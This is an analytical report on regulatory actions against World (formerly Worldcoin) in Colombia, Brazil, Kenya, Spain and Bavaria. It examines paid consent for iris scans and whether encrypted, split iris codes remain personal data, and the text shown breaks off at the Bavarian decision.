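# Colombia's order against Worldcoin compared with cases in Latin America, Spain and Kenya

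## What is World, and why did Colombia close its operation?

World, called Worldcoin until October 2024, is a digital identity project. It issues a credential meant to show that the holder is a human being who has registered only once, and it has paid many of its users in cryptocurrency. Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, develops the technology and runs much of the operation. World Foundation oversees the protocol, the shared technical rules on which the credential depends.

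On 3 October 2025 Colombia's data protection authority ordered both bodies to permanently close their operation in the country, and on 18 June 2026 it rejected their appeal. It had concluded that the people whose irises they scanned never gave valid consent, partly because they were offered money.

### How a person registers

To register with World, a person installs World App, which is also a cryptocurrency wallet, on a phone and then visits a site with an Orb, a device that photographs the eyes and face. World accepted residents over 18 in Cartagena, one of the Colombian cities where it opened in 2024, according to Moss's *Worldcoin Arrives In Cartagena, Colombia Under Ethical And Regulatory Cloud* (2024).

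Software then turns the picture of the iris into a string of characters called an iris code. The system compares the new code with those of everyone who registered earlier to check whether the person already has a credential. If there is no match, the person receives a World ID, which they can use to show other online services that there is a human behind an account. New registrants could also collect WLD, the project's cryptocurrency.

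World says the Orb handles all the images locally and the system deletes them within seconds, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. But to recognise someone who comes back for a second credential, the system has to keep data derived from that person's first scan. Since May 2024, World has split the iris codes into fragments and placed them with several outside parties. Through multi-party computation (World calls its first version SMPC), those parties can compare codes jointly without any one of them seeing a whole code. Several of the Colombian findings concern this retained material and what people knew about it.

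At the time of the charges in August 2024, World had Orbs at 25 locations in Bogotá and six other major cities, according to The Paypers' *Worldcoin's practices questioned by Colombian regulators*. Biometric Update puts registrations at nearly two million by September 2025. The authority refers only to "thousands" of people, which is compatible with that figure but gives little idea of the scale.

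### Law 1581 and its sanctions

The authority is the Superintendencia de Industria y Comercio (SIC), which also enforces competition and consumer protection law. In data cases it applies the Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 1581 de 2012* (2012), or Law 1581. The law implements the constitutional right to know, update and correct the information that others hold about you, which Colombians call habeas data.

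Article 5 of Law 1581 counts biometric data as sensitive data. Article 6 then prohibits the processing of sensitive data altogether, with five exceptions:

- the person has given explicit authorisation;
- the processing protects the vital interests of someone unable to consent;
- a non-profit body with a political, philosophical, religious or trade-union purpose processes data about its own members or regular contacts;
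- the data are necessary for a claim or defence in court;
- the purpose is historical, statistical or scientific, with steps taken to remove identities.

A project that scans the public's irises in order to issue a credential can realistically use only the first of these, authorisation. The law defines authorisation as consent that is prior, express and informed. Article 12 requires whoever asks for it to explain clearly what will happen to the data and why, and to say that answering questions about sensitive data is optional. If the consent does not meet these requirements, the company has no less demanding legal ground to use, and the prohibition applies.

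Article 23 sets out the sanctions, which CryptoRank's *Colombian regulators investigating Worldcoin over privacy concerns* lists as a fine, a suspension of data processing, a temporary closure, and an immediate and permanent closure. Moss gives the limits as 2,000 monthly minimum wages for a fine and six months for a suspension. The statute reserves permanent closure for operations that process sensitive data. It could be applied to World because iris scans are biometric.

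The SIC's announcement of the final order does not weigh the four sanctions against one another, so its reasons for closing the operation have to be inferred from its findings. A fine would have left the Orbs running, and its ceiling does not rise with the number of people scanned. Fines in this field are also modest. *Formato Único Acta de Informe de Gestión* (Rusinque Urrego, 2026), the handover report of the superintendent who left office in March 2026, records more than 110 data protection sanctions over about two years, worth 14,379 million pesos in total, or between three and four million US dollars. A suspension makes sense where a company can fix the fault and resume, for instance by translating a form. But the SIC held that payment had invalidated the consent and that the system kept iris codes by design. On that view, almost every scan already taken was unlawful, and new scans on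 the same terms would be too.

### From the first scans to the final order

Accounts differ slightly on when World started in Colombia. Knobloch writes in *Data protection violation*, an article for the German technology site heise, that World was active there from May 2024. Martin Mazza, Tools for Humanity's regional manager, said at the Cartagena opening on 20 August 2024 that World had arrived 45 days earlier, which would mean early July. They could both be right if World started quietly in May and launched publicly in July. The exact date makes no legal difference, because the deletion order goes back to the start of operations.

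The SIC issued charges on 16 August 2024, in Resolution 46436, and announced them on 21 August, according to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin under fire in Colombia over potential data protection lapses*. The Cartagena opening fell between those two dates. The charges mainly concerned whether people had received clear information before they consented, and whether the companies had procedures for people to exercise their rights.

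The decision took nearly fourteen months, and World kept growing in the meantime. It opened its largest Colombian store, in Bogotá, less than two months before the closure became public. On 3 October 2025, the SIC's directorate for data protection investigations adopted Resolution 78798. Moss's *Colombia Orders Immediate, Definitive Closure of Worldcoin Operations* (2025) gives the fullest account of the 76-page resolution.

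The resolution ordered an "immediate" closure, but the companies did not treat it as immediate. World Foundation called the decision "preliminary and of the first instance" and said that its appeal had suspensive effect, so the order would not bind until a higher office ruled. It said it would "continue operating in a normal and legal manner" in the meantime. The SIC's later conduct is consistent with that reading, since it described the sanction as final only after the appeal and counted the deletion deadline from the resolution's execution rather than its date. The appeal probably allowed World to operate in Colombia for about eight more months.

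The appeal went to the SIC's Delegatura for data protection, the office above the directorate. On 18 June 2026 the Delegatura upheld the first decision in full in Resolution 45710, and no further appeal to the SIC was possible. The news reached the national press on 7 July, in El Colombiano's *SIC dejó en firme el cierre de Worldcoin y Tools for Humanity* (Zapata Quinchía, 2026).

### What the SIC found, and what the companies answered

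The SIC counted five violations of Law 1581. The facts behind them overlap, and they are not equally strong.

The finding on payment attracted the most attention. The SIC held that the offer of money had "conditioned the will" of the people scanned, so their decision was not free, spontaneous or voluntary. It called the resulting consent "uninformed and premature". Law 1581 does not expressly ban paying for data, and its definition of authorisation does not include the word "free". The SIC drew the requirement that consent be free from article 4's principle of liberty, under which processing depends on the person's consent. Brazil's authority had already stopped World from paying for scans in January 2025, but had not banned the scans themselves.

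World answered that the token is optional and "completely separate from the verification process". That may well be true of the software, since the Orb can verify a person who never collects any WLD. But it does not really address the SIC's point, which was about why people came. Someone who comes for the money has been influenced by it, even if the app would have let them decline it.

The second finding concerns the information given to users. Several of the forms and screens shown to Colombians were in English. The SIC also concluded that the companies had processed the iris images in various ways, including creating biometric templates, without making the purposes clear. World replied that users confirm their consent at multiple stages. Repeated confirmation offers some protection against a careless tap, but it does little for people who cannot read the text or aren't told in it what will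 happen to their data.

World's general privacy documents came with addenda, often stricter than the main text, for the European Union, Japan, Argentina and Peru, but the companies wrote none for Colombia. The SIC also found that they lacked clear and effective procedures there for people who wanted to see, correct or delete their data, although article 17 requires a company to adopt an internal manual for handling such requests. The lack of a Colombian addendum is perhaps the hardest finding to contest, because the addenda for Argentina and Peru show that the companies knew how to adapt their terms to a Latin American country's law.

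World's general complaint was that the SIC had relied on "outdated policies and technologies". If the companies had improved their documents by October 2025, that would bear on whether a permanent closure was still proportionate, but not on whether they had broken the law. Radio Santa Fe's *SuperIndustria confirma cierre definitivo en Colombia de World Foundation* (2026), which carries the SIC's announcement of the final order, shows that the SIC judged compliance at the time of collection. The law required a compliant policy before the first scan, so a later policy could not correct the violation for people whom the Orbs had already photographed.

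On security, the SIC held that the companies had failed to demonstrate "appropriate and effective" measures. It relied mainly on their 2021 Information Security Policy, which did not specifically cover biometric data. World answered that it does not store biometric data. The companies look strongest on this finding, because the SIC criticized the proof they offered but did not show that anyone had accessed the data or could easily do so. In the appeal ruling, the Delegatura accepted that encryption and fragmentation are adequate security measures, but insisted that they do not release a company from its other duties. The finding survived the appeal, according to Moss's *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation* (2026), but it would not have justified a closure by itself.

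The fragmentation also raised a problem of consent. World had used multi-party computation since May 2024, but its consent forms did not mention the technique until December 2024. For about seven months, people agreed to a scan without learning that outside parties, including universities and other companies, would hold pieces of their iris code. The SIC also had doubts about how securely those parties kept the fragments and who supervised them. Law 1581 requires consent to be informed when the person gives it, and a reasonable person would want to know who will hold the data. This applies even if, as a defender of World could argue, the new arrangement was safer than a single database and nobody was harmed by not hearing of it.

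The last finding concerns deletion. The companies disclosed in the consent forms that if users asked World to delete their images, their iris code, or "proof of singularity", would remain. But the SIC found that the companies never clearly explained that users could not fully withdraw, because the system needed the code to catch a second registration. On appeal, the companies argued that codes are no longer personal data once they are encrypted and split, which would have resolved the objection. The Delegatura rejected this argument and added that the companies had not explained how deletion works when the data are stored in fragments in several places and the system constantly checks for duplicates.

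This finding is the most awkward for World because better paperwork cannot fix it. The companies could translate a form, write an addendum for Colombia or stop the payments without changing what a World ID is. Erasing a code on request could change it, because someone who registered, had the code erased and came back to an Orb would look like a new person unless the system kept some other trace of the first visit.

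### Foreign companies and the question of notice

The companies also contested the SIC's power to hear the case and the way it had notified them.

The Delegatura's authority over World was fairly easy to establish. Article 2 of Law 1581 applies the law to processing carried out on Colombian territory, article 3 defines processing to include collection, and the Orbs photographed people in Colombian shops. The Delegatura held that the law binds anyone who processes personal data in Colombia, even if only part of the processing happens there and the company has no establishment, branch or formal representative in the country. Authority would be harder to establish over a foreign website that gathers data from Colombians without any equipment in the country, but World's business depended on such equipment.

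The SIC held both bodies responsible, but a future case may assign responsibility differently. In documents on a Spanish case, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD (2026), records the company's position that a European subsidiary of Tools for Humanity has been solely responsible for the Orb data of users in Spain since October 2025. World Foundation remains steward of the World ID protocol but, by the company's account, no longer takes part in the processing. The Colombian case concerned an earlier period.

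Before the first decision, the companies' lawyers asked the SIC to annul the proceedings, arguing that it had not properly notified the companies of the investigation. The SIC refused because the companies had answered its official inquiries from the same email addresses. It treated this as "notification by conclusive conduct", meaning that a party that responds to a case shows that it knows about the case.

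On appeal, the companies relied on the Hague Convention of 1965, a treaty on delivering legal documents to parties in other countries, which Colombia adopted through Law 1073 of 2006. If the treaty had applied, delivery by email might have been defective, and the companies could have challenged the whole proceeding without addressing the merits. The Delegatura answered that the convention covers civil or commercial matters, whereas this was an administrative proceeding to impose a sanction, with its own rules on notice in Colombia's code of administrative procedure. It added that the companies had learned of the case in good time, seen the file, requested evidence, and filed arguments and appeals. This second reason seems to matter more in practice, because rules on notice exist so that a party can defend itself, and both companies had done so at length.

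### What must stop, and what must go

Sources disagree about the order's scope. Moss writes, in both 2025 and 2026, that it covers every operation in Colombia involving personal data. Knobloch and the law firm Castillo Grau's note in Marcasur, *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation*, also describe a ban on processing personal data in the country. The SIC's own announcement, as carried by Radio Santa Fe, is narrower and confirms the closure of the operation in Colombia that involves processing *sensitive* data.

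The narrower version is more likely to be right because it is closest to the SIC's own words and matches the power in article 23, which allows permanent closure only for operations of that kind. In an October 2025 post on X, which Knobloch quotes, the SIC also tied the closure to the collection of biometric data.

The two versions have the same effect for anyone hoping to register, since a World ID of this kind requires a scan. On the narrow reading, Tools for Humanity could perhaps still offer World App in Colombia as an ordinary wallet, with a name or phone number but no biometrics, while the broad reading would rule that out.

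The deletion order is clearer. The two bodies must erase all the sensitive personal data they have collected in Colombia since they began operating, from every database, repository and server that holds it. The SIC expressly included the iris codes. Article 8 of Law 1581 provides for deletion once the SIC has found unlawful conduct, so this part of the order rests on the same findings as the closure.

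An external entity must certify the deletion and attach technical evidence. Moss gives the deadline as one month from the execution of the resolution. For an ordinary database, the certifier would check one company's servers and backups, but here it must also establish that the outside parties holding the fragments have deleted them.

Resolution 45710 ended the case inside the SIC. Castillo Grau's note describes it as final "within the Colombian administrative process", which leaves open a challenge in the courts. The July 2026 reports mention neither a lawsuit nor a deletion certificate, but they appeared within weeks of the ruling, too early to show whether either would follow.

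## Can consent to an iris scan be free when the scan is paid for?

Payment was one of five violations in Colombia, but it was almost the only issue in Brazil. The Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), Brazil's data protection authority, ordered World in January 2025 to stop paying people for scans. By August it had rejected an appeal and two redesigns. Kenya's High Court took a similar view of payment in May 2025 and ordered the companies behind World to destroy the data.

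The Brazilian offer was worth about 600 reais (105 US dollars) in WLD, according to Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025). The company counted at least 400,000 São Paulo residents who accepted a scan between November 2024 and February 2025.

### The consent rule in Brazil

Article 11 of Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, lists the only grounds on which a company may process sensitive data. World relied on consent. The law requires consent to be "free, informed and unambiguous" and given for a specific purpose, so the ANPD, unlike the SIC, did not have to infer from a general principle that consent must be free.

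Article 11 also lets a company process sensitive data without consent to prevent fraud and protect a person's security when an electronic system identifies or authenticates that person. Colombia's Law 1581 has no equivalent, which mattered when World looked for a way around the ANPD's order.

### Why the ANPD stopped the payments

The ANPD opened its inquiry on 11 November 2024. On 23 January 2025 its head of enforcement issued a preventive measure, an order meant to avert harm before an investigation reaches a final finding. World had to suspend financial compensation, in WLD "or in any other format", for any World ID created by scanning someone in Brazil. The enforcement unit acted early because it thought the consent might be invalid and the processing would be irreversible.

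Tools for Humanity appealed four days later. The head of enforcement suspended the order during the appeal, so World could continue the payments for two more weeks. On 10 February the ANPD's board rejected the appeal by four votes to none, according to its minutes, *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 3/2025* (2025). The board also refused the company extra time. Tools for Humanity had said it could stop the payments without risk to the operation, but would need about 45 days.

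Director Miriam Wimmer wrote the opinion on which the board voted. Her colleague Sabbat (2025) quoted it at length in *Voto nº 19/2025/DIR-AS/CD* when the case came back. Wimmer first argued that the company interferes with a decision the law expects the person to make independently, because the company that wants the data also offers the money. The information before the board suggested that money was often the main or only reason for signing up. People gave little or no attention to the future risks or even to the purpose of the scan. Many did not seem to know that they were joining a global identity system, so it was also doubtful that their consent was *informed*.

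Wimmer then argued that the interference grows with economic pressure. Someone who urgently needs money may feel compelled to agree, and an apparent incentive can become the deciding factor in how that person exercises a fundamental right. Sabbat added that World had concentrated its scanning sites in outlying districts and places many low-income people pass through, and that media coverage had publicized the payments.

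This argument applies more strongly to some people than to others. Débora, a 51-year-old from eastern São Paulo, told Global Voices that she saw the scan as "an opportunity to start investing in cryptocurrencies". She came for the money, but her remark does not suggest that she was desperate. Still, the ANPD could hardly ask World to assess each visitor's finances, and its order covered everyone.

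### The March redesign

On 19 February the head of enforcement accepted that Tools for Humanity had complied on time, apparently because it had stopped all scanning in Brazil. On 6 March the company announced that it would resume scanning, with payments, on 25 March.

It proposed four changes. World's websites would appear in Portuguese by default, and a mini-app (a small program inside World App) would gather the information about the service in one place. Staff at the scanning sites would stop explaining the WLD token or helping people claim it. Users would instead claim it through a separate mini-app, which they would have to install themselves and which would release the tokens gradually as they used the service.

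The company argued that the incentive rewarded the use of World App and the token, and had no direct link to the collection of data. Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, the opinion on which the board voted this time, welcomed the clearer information but rejected the rest, because the company had been ordered to suspend payment and had only put a "layer of distance" between the scan and the money. Anyone willing to install one more program would still get paid. The company had some excuse for trying, since the enforcement unit had suggested changes of this kind in an earlier note, as a stopgap until the payments ended.

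The company's description of the token also weakens its claim that the tokens are separate from verification. In a letter of May 2025, it referred to the amount of WLD normally available to anyone in the world who verifies a World ID. People apparently had to verify to receive these tokens, though they could verify without taking them.

The March letter's second proposal was to replace consent with fraud prevention as the legal basis for the scans. Had this worked, the law would not have required consent, and Wimmer's argument about whether payment distorted it would no longer have applied.

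Miola refused to allow the switch. A person who consents can later withdraw, and the other grounds do not necessarily give that right. A company therefore has to choose its ground before it starts and needs a genuine reason to change it. World's data, operations and purpose had not changed, and the only new circumstance the company named was the ANPD's own order. The company had told the ANPD that consent was the most protective ground for users, so by its own account the change would leave them with less protection.

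The enforcement unit thought the move looked like evasion of the order. Miola did not decide whether fraud prevention could have justified the scans if World had relied on it from the start. A future operator might well raise that question, since catching duplicate registrations is arguably a way to prevent fraud.

The board rejected both proposals on 24 March, again unanimously, according to the ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 10/2025* (2025). It also set a fine of 50,000 reais a day if World resumed scanning on the proposed terms. The fine equals about 83 payments of 600 reais, which is small given that World had been scanning more than 3,000 people a day in São Paulo. Miola noted that the ANPD could raise the fine if it proved too weak, and the rules allow a total of up to 50 million reais per violation.

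The enforcement unit had recommended a broader order, which would have halted the processing itself if World restarted on these terms, but the board limited its order to payment. World could still scan people in Brazil with their consent if it stopped paying them and fixed the other defects in that consent. Miola described this as a balance between the company's business and the right to data protection. He also stressed that the ANPD had reached no final view and could still find the consent valid or invalid. Because the order concerns *financial* compensation, there is some room to argue that it does not cover non-cash benefits like those that replaced tokens in Spain.

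### Paying for referrals

On 26 May Tools for Humanity came back with a new business model. It would no longer pay people in Brazil for their own scans, but it would pay them for bringing in others. The scheme had five steps:

1. A person visits an Orb, consents to a scan and receives a World ID, but no WLD.
2. The person waits 24 hours before sending any invitations.
3. Using a mini-app called Invites, the person sends a friend a numeric code, for instance by WhatsApp or email.
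4. The friend visits an Orb and consents to a scan.
5. World pays the *inviter* in WLD.

The enforcement unit, which had opposed the March redesign, found this one compatible with the preventive measure because it appeared to remove the direct link between a person's scan and that person's payment. This is right on a literal reading, since the first person gets nothing for the scan and may never persuade a friend to follow.

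The board disagreed. Sabbat wrote the opinion and signed it on 18 July. Wimmer and the ANPD's president joined it on 1 August, and Digital Policy Alert's *Brazil* dates the decision to 6 August. Sabbat objected that the unit had looked only at the link between scan and payment, and had not asked whether the model as a whole still distorted people's consent. The inviter would earn money solely because World had collected someone else's biometric data. He said this changed the form of the interference but not its essence. He also thought that approval would leave the existing order without effect.

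Sabbat tried to distinguish the company's scheme from the similar referral programmes of transport and financial firms. A newcomer to one of those programmes gets a service, he wrote, whereas here the biometric data was itself the object of the transaction. This seems to be the weakest part of the opinion. World would answer that the World ID is the service, and someone who wants to prove online that they are human does get something from it. Sabbat's stronger point was that the LGPD protects sensitive data more strictly and lets the ANPD regulate or forbid sharing such data for economic gain.

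His point about the flow of money is stronger, and it can be taken further. Only people who have a World ID can earn referral rewards, so someone short of money still has a financial reason to accept a scan. The friend hears about the project from someone who will profit if the friend agrees. The inviter could also offer to split the reward, which would bring back payment for scans through a private arrangement.

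Sabbat complained that the company's repeated redesigns were slowing the main investigation. He sent the case back to the enforcement unit for a full analysis of issues including how well the company anonymises the data, what rights users have, and whether the processing matches its declared purposes.

### The lawsuit in São Paulo

In July 2026 consumer prosecutors in São Paulo sued Tools for Humanity and Amazon's Brazilian cloud company for at least 240 million reais in collective damages, according to *MP processa empresa de escaneamento de irís por práticas abusivas* (Gonçalves, 2026). That equals 600 reais for each of 400,000 people, roughly what World paid each of them, though the prosecutors may have calculated the figure differently.

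The suit draws on the final report of an inquiry by São Paulo's city council. The inquiry began in May 2025, as Biometric Update's *Brazilian parliamentary commission extends investigation into Tools for Humanity* describes. The prosecutors allege misleading advertising, exploitation of vulnerable consumers and defective consent. They put the payments at 300 to 700 reais. InfoMoney's *MP pede R$ 240 milhões por coleta de íris atrelada a pagamento* (2026) reports that they stress the focus on the city's outlying districts. They also allege that World kept granting benefits through its app after the ANPD's order. Proof of this would cast doubt on the ANPD's February 2025 conclusion that the company had complied.

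The prosecutors want the court to order the companies to preserve records and disclose contracts, and to identify which Amazon company hosted the data, according to Albuquerque (2026), in *Ministério Público processa empresas por escaneamento de íris*. Like the ANPD, they object to paid scanning, and they ask for a permanent ban on it. They also want the data already collected to be irreversibly deleted, which the preventive measure did not require. Tools for Humanity told the press that it keeps no biometric databases of Brazilians. Amazon's company said it could not identify the accounts in question.

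The July reports mention no final finding by the ANPD. The ban on payment therefore still appears to be provisional in late 2026, more than a year and a half after the board first upheld it.

### The Kenyan judgment

Kenya's dispute with World started earlier and involved more than payment. The project was collecting data there by 31 May 2021, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from Strathmore University. The Data Protection Commissioner discovered this in March 2022, and in June the commissioner's office told Tools for Humanity to restrict its processing for 60 days or until it gave a clear lawful basis. In September the company's lawyers wrote that the company would proceed despite the directive.

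In July 2023 World offered 25 tokens, worth about 7,000 shillings or 45 US dollars, and more than 350,000 people registered within a week. The authorities suspended the operation on 2 August. Later that month, at the commissioner's request, a court in Nairobi halted any new processing, as JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) reported. The commissioner cancelled the companies' registrations in September.

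Five organisations brought the main case: Katiba Institute, the Law Society of Kenya, the Kenya Human Rights Commission, the International Commission of Jurists and the African Center for Open Governance. The companies argued that these groups should have complained to the commissioner first. In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili of the High Court of Kenya rejected this argument because only individuals whose data are affected can use that procedure. The commissioner was formally on the other side of the case but supported the groups on most points.

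The companies said that participation was voluntary and informed, and that they had not paid anyone "fiat currency" (state-issued money) for data. But Aburili reasoned that people might see the tokens as "an irresistible incentive", especially if they were vulnerable and knew little about their rights, and concluded that their consent was not free. She described the offer as "luring desperate and poor Kenyans".

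That conclusion is rather hasty, because the possibility that some people felt pressure doesn't show that everyone did. The findings about the scanning sites are more damaging. Agents often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf, which isn't consent, whether or not anyone gets paid. The commissioner also pointed out that Orb operators earned a commission for each person they enrolled. World's later referral scheme for Brazil would have given ordinary users the same incentive.

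The court also found that the companies had failed to carry out a proper impact assessment, the written analysis of risks that Kenyan law requires before high-risk processing begins. They had submitted one in June 2022, about a year after the project began collecting data, and updated it in September 2023. The commissioner had found the document unclear about its legal grounds and the validity of consent. Aburili's orders covered inadequate assessments as well as missing ones.

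On 5 May 2025 she prohibited the companies from collecting or processing Kenyans' biometric data through the Orb without an adequate assessment, or with consent induced by cryptocurrency. Any of the companies that had not registered also had to do so. As in Brazil, the ban was conditional, so World could in principle return on different terms. She gave the companies seven days to destroy the data they had already collected, under the commissioner's supervision.

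The commissioner's office has since announced that the companies erased all the iris scans and related identifiers from the 2023 enrolment, according to RegTech Africa. Katiba Institute welcomed this as full compliance. Collection began in 2021, so it is less clear whether the announcement also covers the earlier field tests.

### Payment for other risks

The argument that Wimmer and Aburili share is open to a serious objection. Miners and volunteers in drug trials often accept risks mainly for the pay, and the law does not generally treat their agreement as void. So consent to a scan cannot be invalid just because money was the main reason for it, or even the only reason.

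Poverty cannot be enough to make consent unfree either. If it were, poor people could make fewer valid agreements than rich people, and a rule meant to protect them would cost them income. In São Paulo, 400,000 payments of 300 to 700 reais each come to between 120 and 280 million reais, much of which probably went to people in poorer districts. Anyone who refuses such an offer is also no worse off than before.

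After the Brazilian order, World stopped scanning and told the ANPD that the order had made it unworkable to obtain consent in a way compatible with its strategy. This supports Wimmer's view that people came for the money, but it doesn't settle whether they consented freely. A factory that stopped paying wages would also lose its workers, even if they had freely agreed to work there.

The authorities' best answer is that people who have their irises scanned depend more on consent for protection than miners do. A mine has to follow safety rules whatever its workers agree to, and the workers can leave. With sensitive data, consent is often what makes the processing lawful. If a company can buy that consent from people who give little thought to what they are agreeing to, those people lose much of the protection the law was meant to give them. They also cannot replace their irises, as they could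 a password, if they regret the decision.

This answer depends at least as much on poor information and irreversibility as on payment. A modest payment would be much harder to object to if World explained the scan well, gave people a few days to think about it, and could erase everything if they changed their minds. A permanent ban would then need a better justification than either Wimmer or Aburili gave. A temporary ban is easier to defend because World can start paying again if the ANPD eventually decides that payment is acceptable, although that won't help someone who needed the 600 reais in 2025.

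## Is an iris code still personal data once it is encrypted and split?

Data protection law covers only personal data. World argues that the data it keeps after a scan is no longer personal, because it splits each iris code into fragments that reveal nothing on their own. If that is right, World can keep the fragments without consent and does not have to erase them on request. The SIC rejected this argument in June 2026. Bavaria's data protection authority had already rejected an earlier version of it, while Spain's AEPD has raised doubts without deciding the question.

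### Comparing codes that neither holder can read

Two scans of the same eye rarely produce identical iris codes, so the system counts the positions at which two codes differ, a number called the Hamming distance, and treats a small distance as a match. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) explains how several parties can do this with split codes. Some of these researchers worked for World Foundation, and the group designed the method for World's system.

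Suppose someone registers with a four-bit code, 1011. The system draws four random digits, 7259, and gives them to holder A. Holder B gets four digits chosen so that adding them to A's, one position at a time, and keeping only the last digit of each sum restores the code.

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered code | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A's share | 7 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| B's share | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
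| New visitor's code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first column, 7 + 4 = 11, which leaves 1. Neither A nor B learns anything about the code from its own share, because for every possible four-bit code there is a share the other could hold that would produce it. This is true of A's share, 7259, and of B's.

Now a visitor arrives with the code 1001, which differs from the registered one in one place. Both holders see the visitor's code. Each goes through their own share, adding the digit where the visitor's bit is 0 and subtracting it where the bit is 1:

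- A gets −7 + 2 + 5 − 9 = −9, which counts as 1 in this arithmetic (add 10).
- B gets −4 + 8 + 6 − 2 = 8.

They add these results to the number of 1s in the visitor's code: 1 + 8 + 2 = 11, which leaves 1. That is the right distance, and neither holder has seen the registered code. The method rests on a way of writing the distance between codes *a* and *b* as sums:

$$d(a,b) = \sum_i a_i + \sum_i b_i - 2\sum_i a_i b_i$$

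If *b* is known, each holder can work out their part of these sums alone.

World's codes have 12,800 bits, and its arithmetic wraps around at 65,536 instead of 10. The system checks both eyes and tries each new code in 31 slightly rotated positions. It also uses a mask to ignore bits that eyelashes or other obstructions have spoiled.

Anyone who obtains both 7259 and 4862 can restore the code immediately. The distances can also reveal it. Someone who could submit invented codes would get a distance of 3 for 0000, so the registered code must contain three 1s. They would then get 2 for 1000, so the first bit must be a 1. Two more tests would reveal the rest.

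### From SMPC to AMPC

World's first version, SMPC, worked much like this example. The fullest public description comes from BayLDA (2025), the Bavarian authority for the private sector. Two holders received the new visitor's code in plain text. Each compared it with the shares it held, and one of them added up the distances.

The two holders, Tools for Humanity's German subsidiary and World Foundation's subsidiary Worldcoin Europe, both belonged to the project and used Amazon's cloud for the heavy computation. The contracts included a penalty for merging the shares, but two related companies are a weak safeguard against each other. This account is also hard to reconcile with the SIC's complaint that World failed to tell Colombians in 2024 that universities and other outsiders held the shares, because those outsiders seem to have joined later.

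A second version used three holders and a different way of splitting the codes, according to *World* (2024), an audit note by the security firm Least Authority. AMPC followed in spring 2025. World said AMPC removed "the need to submit iris codes", according to Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025). The Orb now does the splitting, so no holder receives a whole code.

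The network also hides the masks, and it prevents the attack with invented codes described above by revealing only whether there is a match. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* names the new operators as Nethermind, a blockchain engineering company, and institutions at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, KAIST in South Korea and Berkeley. Neither World Foundation nor Tools for Humanity runs a node. These are improvements, and an authority that judged only the 2024 system has not fully answered World's present argument.

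### World's case for anonymity

World told BayLDA that even whole iris codes were not personal data, because it stored them without names, World IDs or other identifiers. It said nobody else could produce a matching code, since only the Orb's cameras took suitable pictures and the conversion algorithm was secret. It also said it used the codes to establish that a visitor was a unique person, without identifying the visitor.

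The point about secrecy is now weaker, because Tools for Humanity told the AEPD in January 2026 that it had released the Orb's hardware as open source.

The argument from splitting the code is better than the argument from encrypting it. According to Tools for Humanity's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the shares of a split code are random, so scanning the same person twice would produce completely different shares. Universities and other trusted bodies store them, which the company says "ensures" that nobody will recombine them or use them for anything except the uniqueness check. On this view, the only personal data left after a scan are the images and codes on the user's phone.

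The argument affects whether users can have their data erased. World told BayLDA that it had offered them this option, by "un-verifying" their World ID, from 2 April to 8 May 2024. When it introduced split codes, it deleted the whole ones and said it had no duty to erase the shares because they were not personal data.

### The SIC's answer

Radio Santa Fe reports that the legal test is whether there is a reasonable possibility of associating information with a determinable person. The SIC's appeal office, the Delegatura, held that the system's ability to recognise registered users, which is its purpose, proved that the data could still be linked to a person, even though one fragment alone could not reconstruct an iris. In its view, encrypting the data after collection protected them but did not make them anonymous.

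This argument is persuasive about the system as a whole. In the toy example, neither A nor B can recognise a returning visitor alone, but together they can do so every time. World would reply that A and B learn only that the same eye has been scanned before, not whose eye it is.

But recognizing someone can affect them a great deal, even if their name is unknown. BayLDA described an online service that blocks a user for breaking its rules. The user cannot return with a new World ID, because the Orb will not register the same person twice. That person therefore stays blocked for as long as the fragments exist. Data that make this possible seem to relate to an individual.

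The Delegatura's objection about deletion raises a real difficulty. The holders can erase one person's fragments only if they can find them, which would mean the fragments are still linked to that person. If the holders cannot find them, the person has no effective right to erasure.

World may have a solution. The user's phone keeps a copy of the shares, so in principle the user could use it to identify the matching entry without giving a name, though the problem of repeat registration would remain.

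World would have lost the Colombian case even if its anonymity argument had succeeded. The Orb has to photograph the person and compute the code before the code can be split. The findings on payment, forms in English and the missing Colombian policy all concern what happened at or before that moment.

### Spain's emergency order

The complaints to the AEPD were about more ordinary problems. People said that World was scanning minors, had not made clear that it was taking biometric data, and would not give them the consent form they had completed. When they tried to withdraw consent, they said, it told them to delete the app. One person reported that the online erasure form required a code that always arrived too late to use.

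In March 2024 the AEPD ordered Tools for Humanity to stop scanning people in Spain and processing the results, and to block the data it had already collected. In the order, *Acuerdo de adopción de medida provisional*, the AEPD doubted that people had been able to consent freely. Unlike the SIC, it based this doubt on the lack of any procedure for withdrawing consent, though it also mentioned the payment.

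Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the authority where a company has its main European establishment leads cross-border cases. For World, that was the Bavarian authority, so the AEPD needed a special power to act. Article 66(1) lets another authority act alone in exceptional circumstances, but only on its own territory and for up to three months. The AEPD justified the urgency by citing the sensitivity of the data, the presence of minors, the number of people involved and the public alarm. The presence of minors is a much better reason than the alarm, which the AEPD measured partly by newspaper and television coverage.

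Tools for Humanity challenged the order before Spain's Audiencia Nacional, which refused that month to suspend it. When the three months ran out, the company made a binding commitment not to resume its activity in Spain until the Bavarian authority had adopted a final decision, according to AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024).

### The Bavarian decision

BayLDA opened its investigation in April 2023, after a query from the French authority and before anyone had complained. It announced its decision on 19 December 2024 in *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024).

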